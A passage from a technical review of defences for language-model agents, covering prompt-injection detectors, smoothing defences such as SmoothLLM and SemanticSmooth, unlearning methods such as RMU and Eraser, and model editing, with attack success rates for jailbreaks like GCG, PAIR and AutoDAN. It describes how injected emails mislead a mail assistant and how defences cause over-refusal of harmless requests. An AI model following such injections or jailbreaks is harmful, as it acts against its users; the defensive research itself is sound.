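An injection detector looks for text that tries to give the agent orders, whether or not the orders are harmful, so it can flag the stranger's email before the mail assistant reads it. A content classifier would not flag that email. Mozilla.ai tested open-source guards in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* and found that they showed some promise in detecting injections but had critical gaps in checking tool calls.

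Detectors can flag harmless text because it contains words typical of injections. One test for this error, released by the developers of the detector PIGuard, uses harmless prompts that contain such words. The same text can also be an attack on one agent and legitimate work for another. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper, gives the example of an injection that a security assistant should analyse but a travel planner should not follow.

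Attackers can also avoid suspicious words. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of deception that works on people. A polite email with a plausible reason for deleting some messages may look like a colleague's. Mail assistants are especially vulnerable because ordinary mail contains many requests.

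Some systems therefore check the agent's actions as well as what it reads. In the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding agent, a probe scans files, web pages and other tool results for injections before they reach the agent, and further checks cover its actions. *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (Hyrax, 2026) reports an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. This weakens the case for designs such as Progent, which ask a person to approve new permissions. But a classifier may recognise planted dangerous commands more easily than the deletion of the wrong email.

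To recognise that deletion, a classifier needs to know what the agent is supposed to be doing. AlignmentCheck, part of the open security toolkit LlamaFirewall, compares the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's request. Copty and colleagues compare them with a profile of the agent's purpose, which a program extracts from company policy, the agent's role and its configuration. In more than 10,000 AgentDojo runs, their classifier ranked a random bad run above a random good one 94.9% of the time, compared with 90.9% for AlignmentCheck. The runs were recorded, so nobody could adapt an injection to the classifier, whereas attackers in the October 2025 joint test of 12 defences adapted theirs to the defences.

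The profile helped most with requests that contain no attack but fall outside the agent's job. The F1 score for these requests rose from 8% to 76% when the classifier received the profile instead of the raw policies and settings. The researchers had a language model write the test cases around each agent's purpose, which probably favours a classifier that knows that purpose.

A profile that contained the rule about fraud inquiries could also help against a hostile employee who openly asks the assistant to delete evidence. But the classifier, like SPML, could not identify a message as evidence from its number alone.

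## Smoothing: answering several altered copies of a request

Some jailbreaks work only with exactly the right wording, so a smoothing defence makes several altered copies of a request, runs the model on each and follows the majority. If the model refuses most of the copies, the user gets a refusal, even if the original wording would have worked. Smoothing doesn't need access to the model's weights, so a developer can add it to a commercial model.

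The two best-known versions are SmoothLLM and SemanticSmooth. SmoothLLM changes characters in the request at random, without regard to meaning. SemanticSmooth rewrites the request in ways meant to preserve its meaning, such as paraphrasing, summarising or translating it. In the text of their survey, Jing and colleagues wrongly cite SmoothLLM as "semantic smoothing" and SemanticSmooth as a "repetition-based" defence, in which the model tries to repeat its own answer. The survey's summary table describes SemanticSmooth correctly.

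### SmoothLLM: changing characters at random

SmoothLLM grew out of a weakness in attacks such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which search for a string of apparent gibberish that makes a model comply when it follows a harmful request. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that changing 10% of the characters in such a string could reduce its success rate to below 1%. Their defence alters the whole request, so it doesn't need to know where the string is:

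1. Make *N* copies of the request and alter *q*% of the characters in each, by inserting random characters, swapping existing ones for random ones, or overwriting one continuous stretch.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Judge whether each answer is a jailbreak. The simplest judge looks for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any answer without one as a jailbreak.
4. Take a majority vote, and return a random answer from the winning side.

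If most copies jailbreak the model, the last step returns a harmful answer. This is reasonable with the simple judge, which can't distinguish a harmful answer from a helpful one, but a developer with a better judge could withhold the answers it flags.

The main tests used Vicuna and Llama 2, two open models from 2023. With character swaps and more than six copies, the success rate of Greedy Coordinate Gradient fell from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. Even two copies reduced it to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. An adaptive version of the attack, optimised against a simplified model of the defence, did no better. SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, in which a second language model writes and revises requests in ordinary English. Across four models, PAIR's average success rate fell from 53% to 21%.

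Random errors also make harmless requests harder to understand. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, overwriting 5% of the characters in 20 copies reduced Llama 2's score from 76.7% to 70.3%, and swapping 5% reduced it to 64.3%. Robey and colleagues report that a variant avoids this loss on another benchmark by returning the model's answer to the unaltered request if the vote finds no jailbreak. As written, however, that rule would return the model's answer to an unaltered attack whenever the altered copies failed to jailbreak the model. The variant's good robustness scores are therefore hard to explain.

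### What the vote adds

Suppose that the system runs five copies and that the model resists the attack in each copy independently with probability *p*. The majority resists if at least three copies do, which has probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If *p* is 0.7, the majority resists with probability 0.84. If *p* is 0.4, it resists with probability only 0.32, worse than a single copy. Adding copies strengthens both effects. With eleven copies, the probabilities are 0.92 and 0.25. A majority vote therefore helps only if the alterations defeat the attack more than half the time.

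A lower threshold for refusing avoids this problem but causes more over-refusal. RA-LLM, a related defence, refuses if more than 10% of the altered copies look harmful. With five copies, one refusal is therefore enough, so at *p* = 0.4 it would stop the attack with probability 0.92. But if the model wrongly refused each copy of a harmless request 5% of the time, the system would refuse 23% of harmless requests, compared with about 0.1% under majority voting. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) reports tests in which Greedy Coordinate Gradient succeeded against RA-LLM 1% of the time and DAN, a set of hand-written jailbreaks, succeeded 32% of the time.

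### The guarantee and its assumptions

Robey and colleagues prove a formula for the probability that SmoothLLM stops an attack. They assume that the attack is a string at the end of the request and that the string is "*k*-unstable", meaning that it fails if at least *k* of its characters change and works otherwise. The probability that the attack fails on one copy is then the probability that the random changes alter at least *k* characters of the string.

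In the tests on Llama 2, the average attack was about 168 characters long, and the string made up the last 96. Swapping 5% of the characters changes eight in each copy. If two changes are enough to break the string, the formula gives each copy a 99% chance of resisting, and a vote over ten copies almost never fails. If five are needed, each copy has a 51% chance of resisting, and the vote has about a 66% chance. If eight are needed, every change has to fall within the string, so each copy resists less than 1% of the time and the vote gives almost no protection.

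A developer can't know *k* for an attack that nobody has seen. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the assumption by allowing a small share of the sufficiently altered strings to keep working, but it still requires the attack to contain a fragile string, which an attack written in ordinary sentences doesn't have.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, derive a condition that applies to any smoothing defence. A majority vote stops an attack with probability at least 1 − ε if each copy resists with probability

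α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) ÷ 2N)

With ten copies, the bound requires α to be at least 0.89 for a 95% chance of stopping the attack. The paper calls this bound tight, but an exact calculation for this case gives about 0.70. A more serious limitation is that the guarantee takes α as given, while an attacker will look for wording that lowers it.

### SemanticSmooth: rewriting the request

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, wanted alterations that would disrupt attacks written in plain English and do less damage to harmless requests. They used seven: correcting the spelling, putting verbs in the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating into French, summarising, paraphrasing and reformatting the request under headings. The procedure is:

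1. A small network reads the request and assigns a probability to each kind of rewrite.
2. The system draws ten rewrites from these probabilities, and the model carries them out.
3. The model answers each rewritten copy separately.
4. A judge, GPT-3.5 in these tests, marks each answer as a refusal or not, and the system returns a random answer from the majority.

Training rewarded the network when the model refused a rewritten attack or correctly answered a rewritten harmless request. The network learned to favour summarising and reformatting for attacks, since both can remove a fictional setting that misleads the model. For harmless requests, it favoured spelling and tense changes, which barely alter the request.

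The table shows results for Vicuna on 50 harmful requests per attack, with ten altered copies of each request. The AutoDAN attack automatically refines hand-written jailbreaks. The researchers prepared the fixed attacks against the undefended model.

| Vicuna-13B | Undefended | SmoothLLM, 10% swaps | SemanticSmooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient succeeds, fixed | 100% | 0% | 2% |
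| PAIR succeeds, fixed | 100% | 46% | 20% |
| AutoDAN succeeds, fixed | 100% | 56% | 26% |
| PAIR succeeds, adaptive | 76% | 48% | 34% |
| AutoDAN succeeds, adaptive | 90% | 56% | 42% |
| Detailed instructions followed | 46.8% | 18.7% | 44.2% |
| AlpacaEval comparisons won | 86.9% | 58.7% | 84.4% |

SemanticSmooth loses much less usefulness than SmoothLLM, though on Llama 2 the share of detailed instructions followed still fell from 44.7% to 31.1%. The network was trained on other examples of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, PAIR and the detailed instructions, which may have improved its results on those tests. It was not trained on AutoDAN or AlpacaEval, but SemanticSmooth outperformed SmoothLLM on both. Even so, adaptive attacks succeeded at least a third of the time.

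SemanticSmooth also requires more calls than SmoothLLM. SmoothLLM alters the copies with ordinary code, so ten copies take ten calls to the model. SemanticSmooth requires another ten calls to rewrite the copies and ten more to the judge.

Lin and colleagues combine the two methods by damaging each copy at random and then rewriting it. On a smaller version of Vicuna, adaptive PAIR attacks succeeded 22% of the time against the combination, 28% against SemanticSmooth and 60% against SmoothLLM. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds random noise to the embeddings instead of changing the text, then combines the results token by token.

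### When every copy carries the same attack

The five-copy calculation uses the same *p* for every attack and treats the copies as independent. Suppose instead that 70% of attacks fail on every copy and the other 30% succeed on every copy. A vote over any number of copies then resists 70% of attacks, the same as a single copy. Even if the alterations are random, the copies share the meaning of the original request. If the attack depends on that meaning, it succeeds or fails on all the copies together.

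In an example from Ji and colleagues, the attacker asks about a poisoning as part of a detective story. Vicuna refused the summary and the reformatted version but answered the other five rewrites, so a vote with one copy of each would have favoured the attacker. Rewriting can also make an attack clearer. When Vicuna paraphrased 100 requests with gibberish strings, it turned 83 of the strings into readable instructions, such as to use a cheerful tone or to write the answer as computer code.

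In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested this weakness on newer open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They collected 100 jailbreaks that rely on meaning, such as role-play and invented scenarios, mostly from public sources. The attackers did not adapt to the defences.

| Attack success rate | Undefended | SmoothLLM | Semantic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 32% |
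| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 4, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all six models | 13.3% | 15.2% | 16.0% |

The increases in the averages are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that either defence helped. Phi-4's rise under SmoothLLM would be statistically significant on its own, but it is the largest increase among the 30 results that Pratap and colleagues compared across five defences, so chance may explain part of it. The choice of model affected the results far more than the choice of defence.

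They also tested Erase-and-Check, which deletes increasing amounts from the end of a request and has a filter check each shortened version. In each of the 1,800 records, the filter gave all the shortened versions the same verdict, as one would expect if the harmful meaning is spread throughout the text.

More copies don't solve this problem. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested SemanticSmooth, using only summaries as the altered copies, against disguised requests to models that read images as well as text. A combination of attacks succeeded 81% of the time with five copies and 83% with ten, a difference that chance could easily explain.

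### Asking the model to check itself

A model can also check its own answer without a vote. *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* (2024) asks the model to repeat the answer it has just written and measures how closely the two texts match. A safety-trained model may refuse to repeat harmful text, so a poor match suggests a jailbreak. The system can stop after the first few tokens of the repeat, so the number of tokens it generates for the check doesn't grow with the length of the answer.

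A more direct check asks the model whether a request is harmful before it answers. When Ji and colleagues tried this on Vicuna, PAIR succeeded 30% of the time with fixed attacks and 44% with adaptive ones, and adaptive AutoDAN attacks succeeded 70% of the time. The check also wrongly flagged 10.9% of harmless instructions on Vicuna, 20.7% on Llama 2 and 2.2% on GPT-3.5. It takes only one short extra call, but wording that misleads the model when it answers may also mislead it when it checks. Jing and colleagues list similar newer systems, including SelfDefend and SELF-GUARD, as inference-time self-protection because they act while the model is running.

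### What smoothing would mean for an agent

The tests of SmoothLLM and SemanticSmooth scored text answers, and an agent adds several difficulties. One is the extra computation, because an agent calls its model at every step. With ten copies, a task of 20 steps would take 200 calls with SmoothLLM and 400 with SemanticSmooth, not counting the judge. Running copies in parallel can save time but not computation. On Vicuna, SmoothLLM took 3.7 seconds with two copies and 4.2 with ten, while the combined method of Lin and colleagues rose from 1.6 seconds to 7.7. *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (2025) smooths both the messages between agents and each agent's own decisions, which multiplies the calls further.

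Alterations can also change what the agent does. If the system swaps 5% of the characters, a 20-character file name stays intact in only about 36% of copies, and a four-digit amount in about 81%. Rewriting avoids random typos, but a summary of "delete the newsletters, except those from March" might leave out the exception. Lin and colleagues avoid acting on altered text by using the vote only to decide whether to run the original request, which the system does if the model answers most of the altered copies. An agent could do the same, though its final run might take different actions from the ones it proposed in the copies.

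The vote also has to come before any action. A chatbot can discard four answers and show the fifth, but an agent that ran five copies with working tools might delete messages in two of them before the other three refused. At each step, the system would have to hold back the proposed tool calls, compare them and carry out only the winning one. It would also need a rule for proposals that partly agree, such as when two copies propose deleting the same message but one also proposes deleting another.

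Smoothing would do little to protect the mail assistant. If the employee under investigation asks it to delete three messages from March, every paraphrase is still an ordinary request to delete three messages. Smoothing the user's request would not affect a stranger's email. The system could smooth the email too, but an accurate summary would preserve the instruction to delete the bank's messages.

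Stored notes suit the method better because they are separate items that can be left out at random. *SMSR* (2026) randomly deletes some of the notes that an agent retrieves from memory, so that a few poisoned ones are less likely to determine the answer. Its guarantee holds only if the number of retrieved notes that the attacker controls stays within a limit.

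## Unlearning: removing harmful knowledge from a model

Classifiers and smoothing can stop a dangerous answer from reaching the user, but the knowledge needed to write it remains in the model, and a jailbreak that gets past these defences can extract it. Unlearning is further training meant to remove that knowledge.

Unlearning first drew attention as a response to privacy laws that might require a company to remove one person's data from a trained model. Retraining a large language model without the data would cost too much. Hazardous knowledge is harder to specify than one person's data, because it covers a whole field and nobody has a complete list of what the model should lose. Researchers therefore describe it with examples, using a forget set of the kind of text the model should forget and a retain set of text that represents everything it should still know.

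Jing and colleagues class unlearning as a form of repair, but the best-known experiments start with models that have not been tampered with. They therefore test unlearning as a precaution and provide little evidence about whether it can undo tampering.

### RMU: scrambling the activations

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) created a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing that knowledge from models. The test, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. One version of the paper lists 4,157 questions and the conference version lists 3,668. Publishing questions about actual weapons would help attackers, so the experts who wrote the test asked about related knowledge, such as the components of a dangerous technique. They also withheld 122 sensitive biology questions. Models scored about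 as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public test is a reasonable substitute.

Their method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), changes the activations at one chosen layer, which is one stage in the series of computations that a model performs on each token. Training minimises

L = mean_F ‖M(t) − c·u‖² + α · mean_R ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

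The first mean is over the tokens *t* in the forget set F, and the second is over those in the retain set R. M(t) is the list of activations that the model being trained computes for token *t* at the chosen layer, and M₀(t) is the original model's list. The vector *u* is a random direction of length 1, drawn once and then kept fixed. The number *c* sets how far along that direction the activations should go, and α sets the weight of the second term. The symbol ‖ ‖² stands for squared distance.

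The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards *c·u*, a point unrelated to the text. Later layers cannot process these activations properly, so the model writes gibberish. The second term keeps the activations for harmless text close to their original values. An earlier version of the method steered towards a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge. Li and colleagues found that the large size of the activations produced the effect, so a random direction worked equally well.

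The forget set contained biology papers and GitHub passages about cyberattacks. The retain set was Wikipedia text. The researchers had also collected harmless biology and computing texts for the retain set, but RMU worked better with unrelated material, which was less likely to reteach the model the forgotten subject. Training changed weights in only three layers, though some forms of model editing change just one.

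| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

MMLU is an exam covering 57 subjects, and in MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades the model's conversation. Guessing would score 25% on WMDP, so all three models lost most of the knowledge the test can detect. Of three older unlearning methods, the one that worked best on WMDP biology reduced Zephyr's score only to 43.8%, and it also lowered the MMLU score by seven points. Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure the benefit would justify the damage. Zephyr's chemistry score stayed at 45.8%, so RMU had not simply made the model bad at hard multiple-choice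 questions.

The MMLU averages don't show the large losses in subjects close to the removed knowledge. Yi-34B's score fell from 57.2% to 22.3% on virology, slightly below chance, and from 84% to 46% on computer security. A medical student or a network administrator would notice the difference. Li and colleagues suggest that providers could offer the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals.

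They also ran a small jailbreak test on Yi-34B, with one biology question and one cybersecurity question. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the automated attack that had often succeeded against StruQ, got answers from the original model within 50 rounds of search, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. Other researchers later extracted hazardous information from RMU models with hand-written attacks.

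### Eraser and Safe Unlearning: forgetting harmful answers

WMDP measures what a model knows, while two other methods from 2024 target jailbreaks directly. Jailbreaks can disguise the same question in many ways, but the harmful answers tend to be similar, so training against the answers could protect a model from disguises that nobody has thought of yet.

*Eraser* is one of these methods. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Eraser*, took 520 harmful requests from a public collection and had a model without safety training answer them. They then trained Llama-2-7B-chat with the loss

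L = max(0, γ + L_f) + L_h + L_r

L_f is the log-probability of the harmful answers, so reducing it makes those answers less likely. Random text before and after each request imitates the way jailbreaks disguise requests. Once L_f falls below −γ, the first term becomes zero and stops lowering L_f further. The researchers added this limit because they found that too much unlearning damages the model.

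L_h protects ordinary knowledge. A model trained on L_f alone could no longer list specific uses of a common chemical mentioned in a harmful answer, although the chemical is also used as a fertiliser and a food preservative. Lu and colleagues therefore extracted the things mentioned in the harmful answers, asked the original model harmless questions about them, and trained the new model to match the original's replies. L_r trains the new model to match the original's refusals, so that it still explains why it won't help.

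| Llama-2-7B-chat | Before Eraser | After Eraser |
|---|---|---|
| AIM, a fixed role-play prompt, succeeds | 19.6% | 0.6% |
| AutoDAN succeeds | 24.6% | 2.9% |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient succeeds | 40.6% | 8.3% |
| PAP, which rewrites requests persuasively, succeeds | 67.3% | 8.8% |
| Average score on seven general tests | 63.6% | 63.8% |

This test used the same requests as training. On 417 newly worded requests about the same topics, PAP's success rate fell by a similar amount, from 77.0% to 8.2%. The model refused only one more of 150 harmless questions that mentioned dangerous topics than before.

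In a control experiment, Lu and colleagues replaced the harmful answers with random tokens, which contain no knowledge to forget, and trained on L_f alone. AIM's success rate still fell from 19.6% to 5.4%, while the average general score dropped by about two points. Damaging a model evidently makes it worse at following any instructions, including harmful ones. When they restored the other two terms but kept the random tokens, general ability recovered and AIM's success rate rose back to 19.0%. The content of the harmful answers therefore matters to Eraser's success, at least against AIM, the only attack in this comparison.

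Safe Unlearning needs fewer examples. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, used a forget set of 100 harmful questions, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and a retain set of 1,000 ordinary conversations. It contained no jailbreak prompts. The forgetting term is

L_forget = −log σ( −β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] )

where *x* is the question, *y* is the harmful answer, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the new and original models give it. This is SecAlign's loss without the part for the wanted answer. Its push weakens as the harmful answer becomes less likely, so it does gradually what Eraser's threshold does abruptly. Two more terms teach the model to give the refusals and to keep answering ordinary questions.

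Zhang and colleagues tested the resulting model on 100 different harmful questions and compared it with a model trained on the same data using RMU and a model trained only on refusals.

| Llama-3.1-8B | No defence | Refusals alone | RMU | Safe Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written jailbreaks succeed | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| AutoDAN succeeds | 91% | 78% | 11% | 1% |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient succeeds | 73% | 68% | 8% | 4% |
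| PAIR succeeds | 80% | 69% | 9% | 15% |
| MMLU score | 67.8% | 67.7% | 66.6% | 67.4% |
| Harmless but alarming requests refused | 4.0% | 4.4% | 11.6% | 29.6% |

The improvement is large, though the first column may make it look slightly larger than it is. To make the comparison fair, the researchers had fine-tuned the "undefended" model on the ordinary conversations, which can weaken a model's original safety training. The last row shows that Safe Unlearning also made Llama refuse more than a quarter of the harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. On Mistral-7B, these refusals rose only from 2.8% to 7.2%, but PAIR still succeeded 26% of the time. Adding such harmless requests to the training data can reduce over-refusal.

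*SafeLLM* (2025), a later method of the same kind, reports lower attack success rates than both Eraser and Safe Unlearning on three older models.

Zhang and colleagues' main finding is what they call a ripple effect, in which a model that unlearns answers about theft also stops explaining how to build a bomb. They found that harmful answers on different topics produce similar activations and share steps and opening phrases, so training against some of them affects the rest. But instructions for theft contain few facts about explosives, so it seems more likely that the model learned to avoid a recognisable type of answer than that it lost each fact separately. They cite the extremely low probability the model gives to harmful answers as evidence of forgetting, though this fits either explanation.

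### Removed or only suppressed?

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, make the distinction precise. Suppose that the World Health Organization had begun in 1949 instead of 1948. If unlearning really removes the date from a model, the final weights should be the same in either case, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

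where Y is the correct answer, θ is the original set of weights and U(θ) is the set after unlearning. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If knowing the weights would help someone work out the date, the model has only hidden it.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so researchers rely on indirect tests. Multiple-choice questions show only whether the model gives the right answer. Li and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of RMU models, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. But Deeb and Roger point out that a probe can miss information that remains in the weights. A third test is to train the model further and see whether the knowledge returns. But if the new training material contains the forgotten facts, the model may simply be learning them again. This ambiguity affects Li and colleagues' test, in which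 further training on the cybersecurity forget set restored the lost score.

Deeb and Roger tested unlearning with facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They trained the unlearned model further on some of these facts and scored it only on the rest, so the further training could not teach it the answers. For every unlearning method they tested on knowledge from the model's original training, including RMU, the model regained at least 88% of its accuracy before unlearning.

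The 88% is a share of the model's original accuracy, which includes lucky guesses. If a model originally scored 65% on four-option questions, 88% of that would be 57%. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing from both scores leaves 32 of the original 40 points, or about 80% of the original knowledge. Most of the knowledge was still there, but unlearning may have removed some of it. Deeb and Roger also warn that unlearning may look more durable when researchers first teach a model invented facts and then remove them, as some evaluations do.

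An informal study of RMU's activations, *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow*, found that cancelling the scrambling restored about 71% of the biology score Zephyr had lost and 45% of the cybersecurity score. The rest did not return, so RMU may also have disrupted something deeper. In a reply, one of RMU's developers wondered whether RMU should still count as unlearning or as a robust form of refusal. *JPU* (2026) reports a similar weakness in defences aimed at jailbreaks, with "jailbreak paths" still active in models after unlearning.

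How much this matters depends on who can change the model. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers, outsiders can usually only send text, and suppression that withstands their attacks may be enough. If the company lets customers fine-tune the model, Li and colleagues note that it can apply unlearning again before they use the fine-tuned version. A developer that has published the weights can't do this, and Li and colleagues concede that attackers can easily put the knowledge back into open models.

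The simpler tests remain common. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses RMU as a baseline and measures forgetting by WMDP accuracy. Its new method scores lower than RMU on both hazardous subjects and slightly higher on MMLU, but those scores alone can't show whether the knowledge is gone.

### Starting from a model that never had the knowledge

One response to the suppression problem is distillation, which here means training a new model to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs and then discarding the unlearned model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues argued that the new model should not inherit hidden knowledge, because it learns only from those outputs. A new model with random initial weights did resist relearning much better than the unlearned original. Training one from scratch takes a lot of computation, so they also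 developed a version that needs less because it starts from a partly randomised copy of the old model. On small language and arithmetic tasks, this version could match a model trained without the unwanted data while using 60% to 80% of the computation.

The other response is to remove dangerous text before training. In 2024, Deeb and Roger considered this impractical because training datasets are so large and the model would have to be retrained from scratch. The following year, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did it in *Deep Ignorance*, using automatic filters to remove text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did no worse on unrelated subjects. They also withstood further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models protected by methods applied after training could withstand.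 However, they could still use dangerous information in the prompt. This is a serious gap for an agent with a search tool, because it can retrieve the information that was filtered out.

A large commercial release has also used filtering. The Chinese company Moonshot left cyberattack material out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that filtering lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so the new model kept about five-sixths of the improvement it would have had without filtering.

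This is a weaker test of filtering than the one by O'Brien and colleagues. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as K3 and different mainly in its later training, so anything the base had already learned about cyberattacks would have remained. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve at the same time. A filter can leave out attack instructions, but preventing the model from learning to read code and find mistakes in it would make it a worse programmer. The same problem limits unlearning in cybersecurity, where Li and colleagues warn that removing knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers.

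### What a misled agent would have to forget

All these methods are designed for cases where the danger lies in something the model knows, such as when a user asks an agent for help with a weapon. They don't address an agent's mistakes about who may give it orders. If a mail assistant deletes the bank's messages because a stranger told it to, the problem isn't dangerous knowledge that unlearning could remove.

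Trying to build a forget set for this case shows the difficulty. The set would have to contain requests to delete email, but so would the retain set, since staff make them too. Suppose that RMU trained on the same request in both sets, in equal amounts. For activations *m* at the chosen layer and original activations *m₀*, the lowest loss is at

m = (c·u + α·m₀) ÷ (1 + α)

Li and colleagues set α to 1,200 for Zephyr-7B. At that value, the activations would move less than a thousandth of the way towards the random target, and the assistant would behave almost exactly as before. With a much smaller α, the assistant would become worse at deleting email, whoever asked it to. The two requests differ in who sent them and what the sender may do, so a defence has to use that information, as structured queries and permission rules do.

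The assistant needs no hazardous knowledge to carry out the hostile employee's request either. Zhang and colleagues found a related weakness even in ordinary jailbreak tests, where many of the attacks that still worked against their unlearned models asked for something open-ended, such as a post arguing that disabled people are a burden on the economy. A model can write this kind of text without any particular dangerous fact.

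## Model editing: changing a few weights to stop harmful answers

Model editing changes a small, chosen part of a model's weights. An edit can work from a single example, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually takes many and may adjust every weight. Researchers first developed editing to correct outdated facts. ROME and MEMIT, two widely used methods for this, use the subject of a sentence to find the weights to change. A jailbreak often has no clear subject because the harmful question may sit inside several sentences of role-play, so safety researchers needed other ways to choose the weights.

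Jing and colleagues class editing, like unlearning, as repair, but its main experiments also start with models that nobody has tampered with.

### DINM: one example and one layer

Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring (DINM) takes its name from the monitoring of patients' nerves during surgery. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, describe the procedure:

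1. Take one jailbreak prompt, together with an unsafe answer and a refusal.
2. Run both answers through the model and compare the activations after each layer. Choose the layer where they are furthest apart.
3. In that layer, select the last weight matrix of the feed-forward block, which determines what the block passes on. Keep all other weights fixed.
4. Adjust the matrix in ten training steps, so that the refusal becomes more likely while the response to a harmless request stays nearly the same.

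The last step minimises

L = −c · log P′(y | x) + KL( P′(· | q) ‖ P(· | q) )

where *x* is the jailbreak prompt, *y* is the refusal and *q* is the harmless request. P and P′ are the probabilities that the original and edited models give to an answer. KL measures how far the two models' responses to *q* differ, and *c*, set to 0.1, is the weight of the first term. DINM also adds a fixed sentence to the end of every prompt, asking the model to answer correctly if the request is reasonable.

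To test the method, Wang and colleagues built SafeEdit, a benchmark that combines 540 harmful questions in nine categories with 48 jailbreak templates. A classifier labels each answer safe or unsafe. The benchmark also measures the model's general ability and its fluency, which falls when text repeats itself.

| Measure (higher is better) | Llama-2-7B-chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to the prompt used for the edit | 44.4% → 96.0% | 41.3% → 95.4% |
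| Same question without a jailbreak | 84.3% → 95.6% | 50.0% → 99.2% |
| Same question, different jailbreak | 22.0% → 77.3% | 47.2% → 95.0% |
| Different question, same jailbreak | 46.6% → 96.6% | 43.3% → 99.6% |
| Different question and jailbreak | 21.2% → 77.5% | 48.7% → 93.6% |
| Fluency | 6.66 → 5.28 | 5.34 → 4.58 |
| Trivia questions | 55.2% → 53.4% | 51.2% → 47.5% |
| Summarising | 22.3 → 20.2 | 16.4 → 13.0 |

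The edit and the added sentence both made the answers safer. Averaged over the five attack measures, Mistral's answers were safe 46.1% of the time at first, 71.6% with only the added sentence, 80.3% with only the edit and 96.6% with both.

The drop in trivia score also depends on which example is used for the edit. The score of 47.5% comes from one edit, and edits on two other examples left scores of 44.6% and 36.6%. Some of the loss came from refusing harmless questions. For example, edited models usually responded to a question about which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court with an apology and a statement that they had no opinions. Even so, the edit did much less damage to Mistral than conventional training. In a separate comparison, direct preference optimisation on the full training set stopped 93.7% of attacks and reduced the trivia score to 6.1%, while DINM stopped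 97.1% and left an average score of 42.9%.

### Layer-specific editing

In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) looked for the layers that make a model refuse. They removed runs of consecutive layers until the model answered harmful questions it would normally decline, and counted which layers were most often missing when it did. These "safety layers" were mostly near the start of the model.

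They then looked for layers that favour harmful answers. A model normally turns only its last layer's activations into words, but the same step also works on earlier layers and shows what each would say next. The toxic score of a layer is

T = v(harmful token) ÷ max(v)

where *v* lists the layer's scores for every possible next token. If a layer gives "Sorry" 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4, and "Sure" begins the harmful answer, T is 0.67. Layers that averaged above 0.5 became targets.

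Layer-specific editing (LED) trains the safety layers and a few middle layers until these target layers also favour a refusal, without changing the target layers themselves. In Mistral, the target layers were 29–31, and LED changed layers 2–6 and 13–15. It used 200 harmful prompts to find the safety layers and make the edit, so it needs more data than DINM.

| Attack success rate | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
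|---|---|---|
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 100% → 10.9% | 43.3% → 0% |
| PAIR | 85.0% → 8.1% | 2.1% → 0% |
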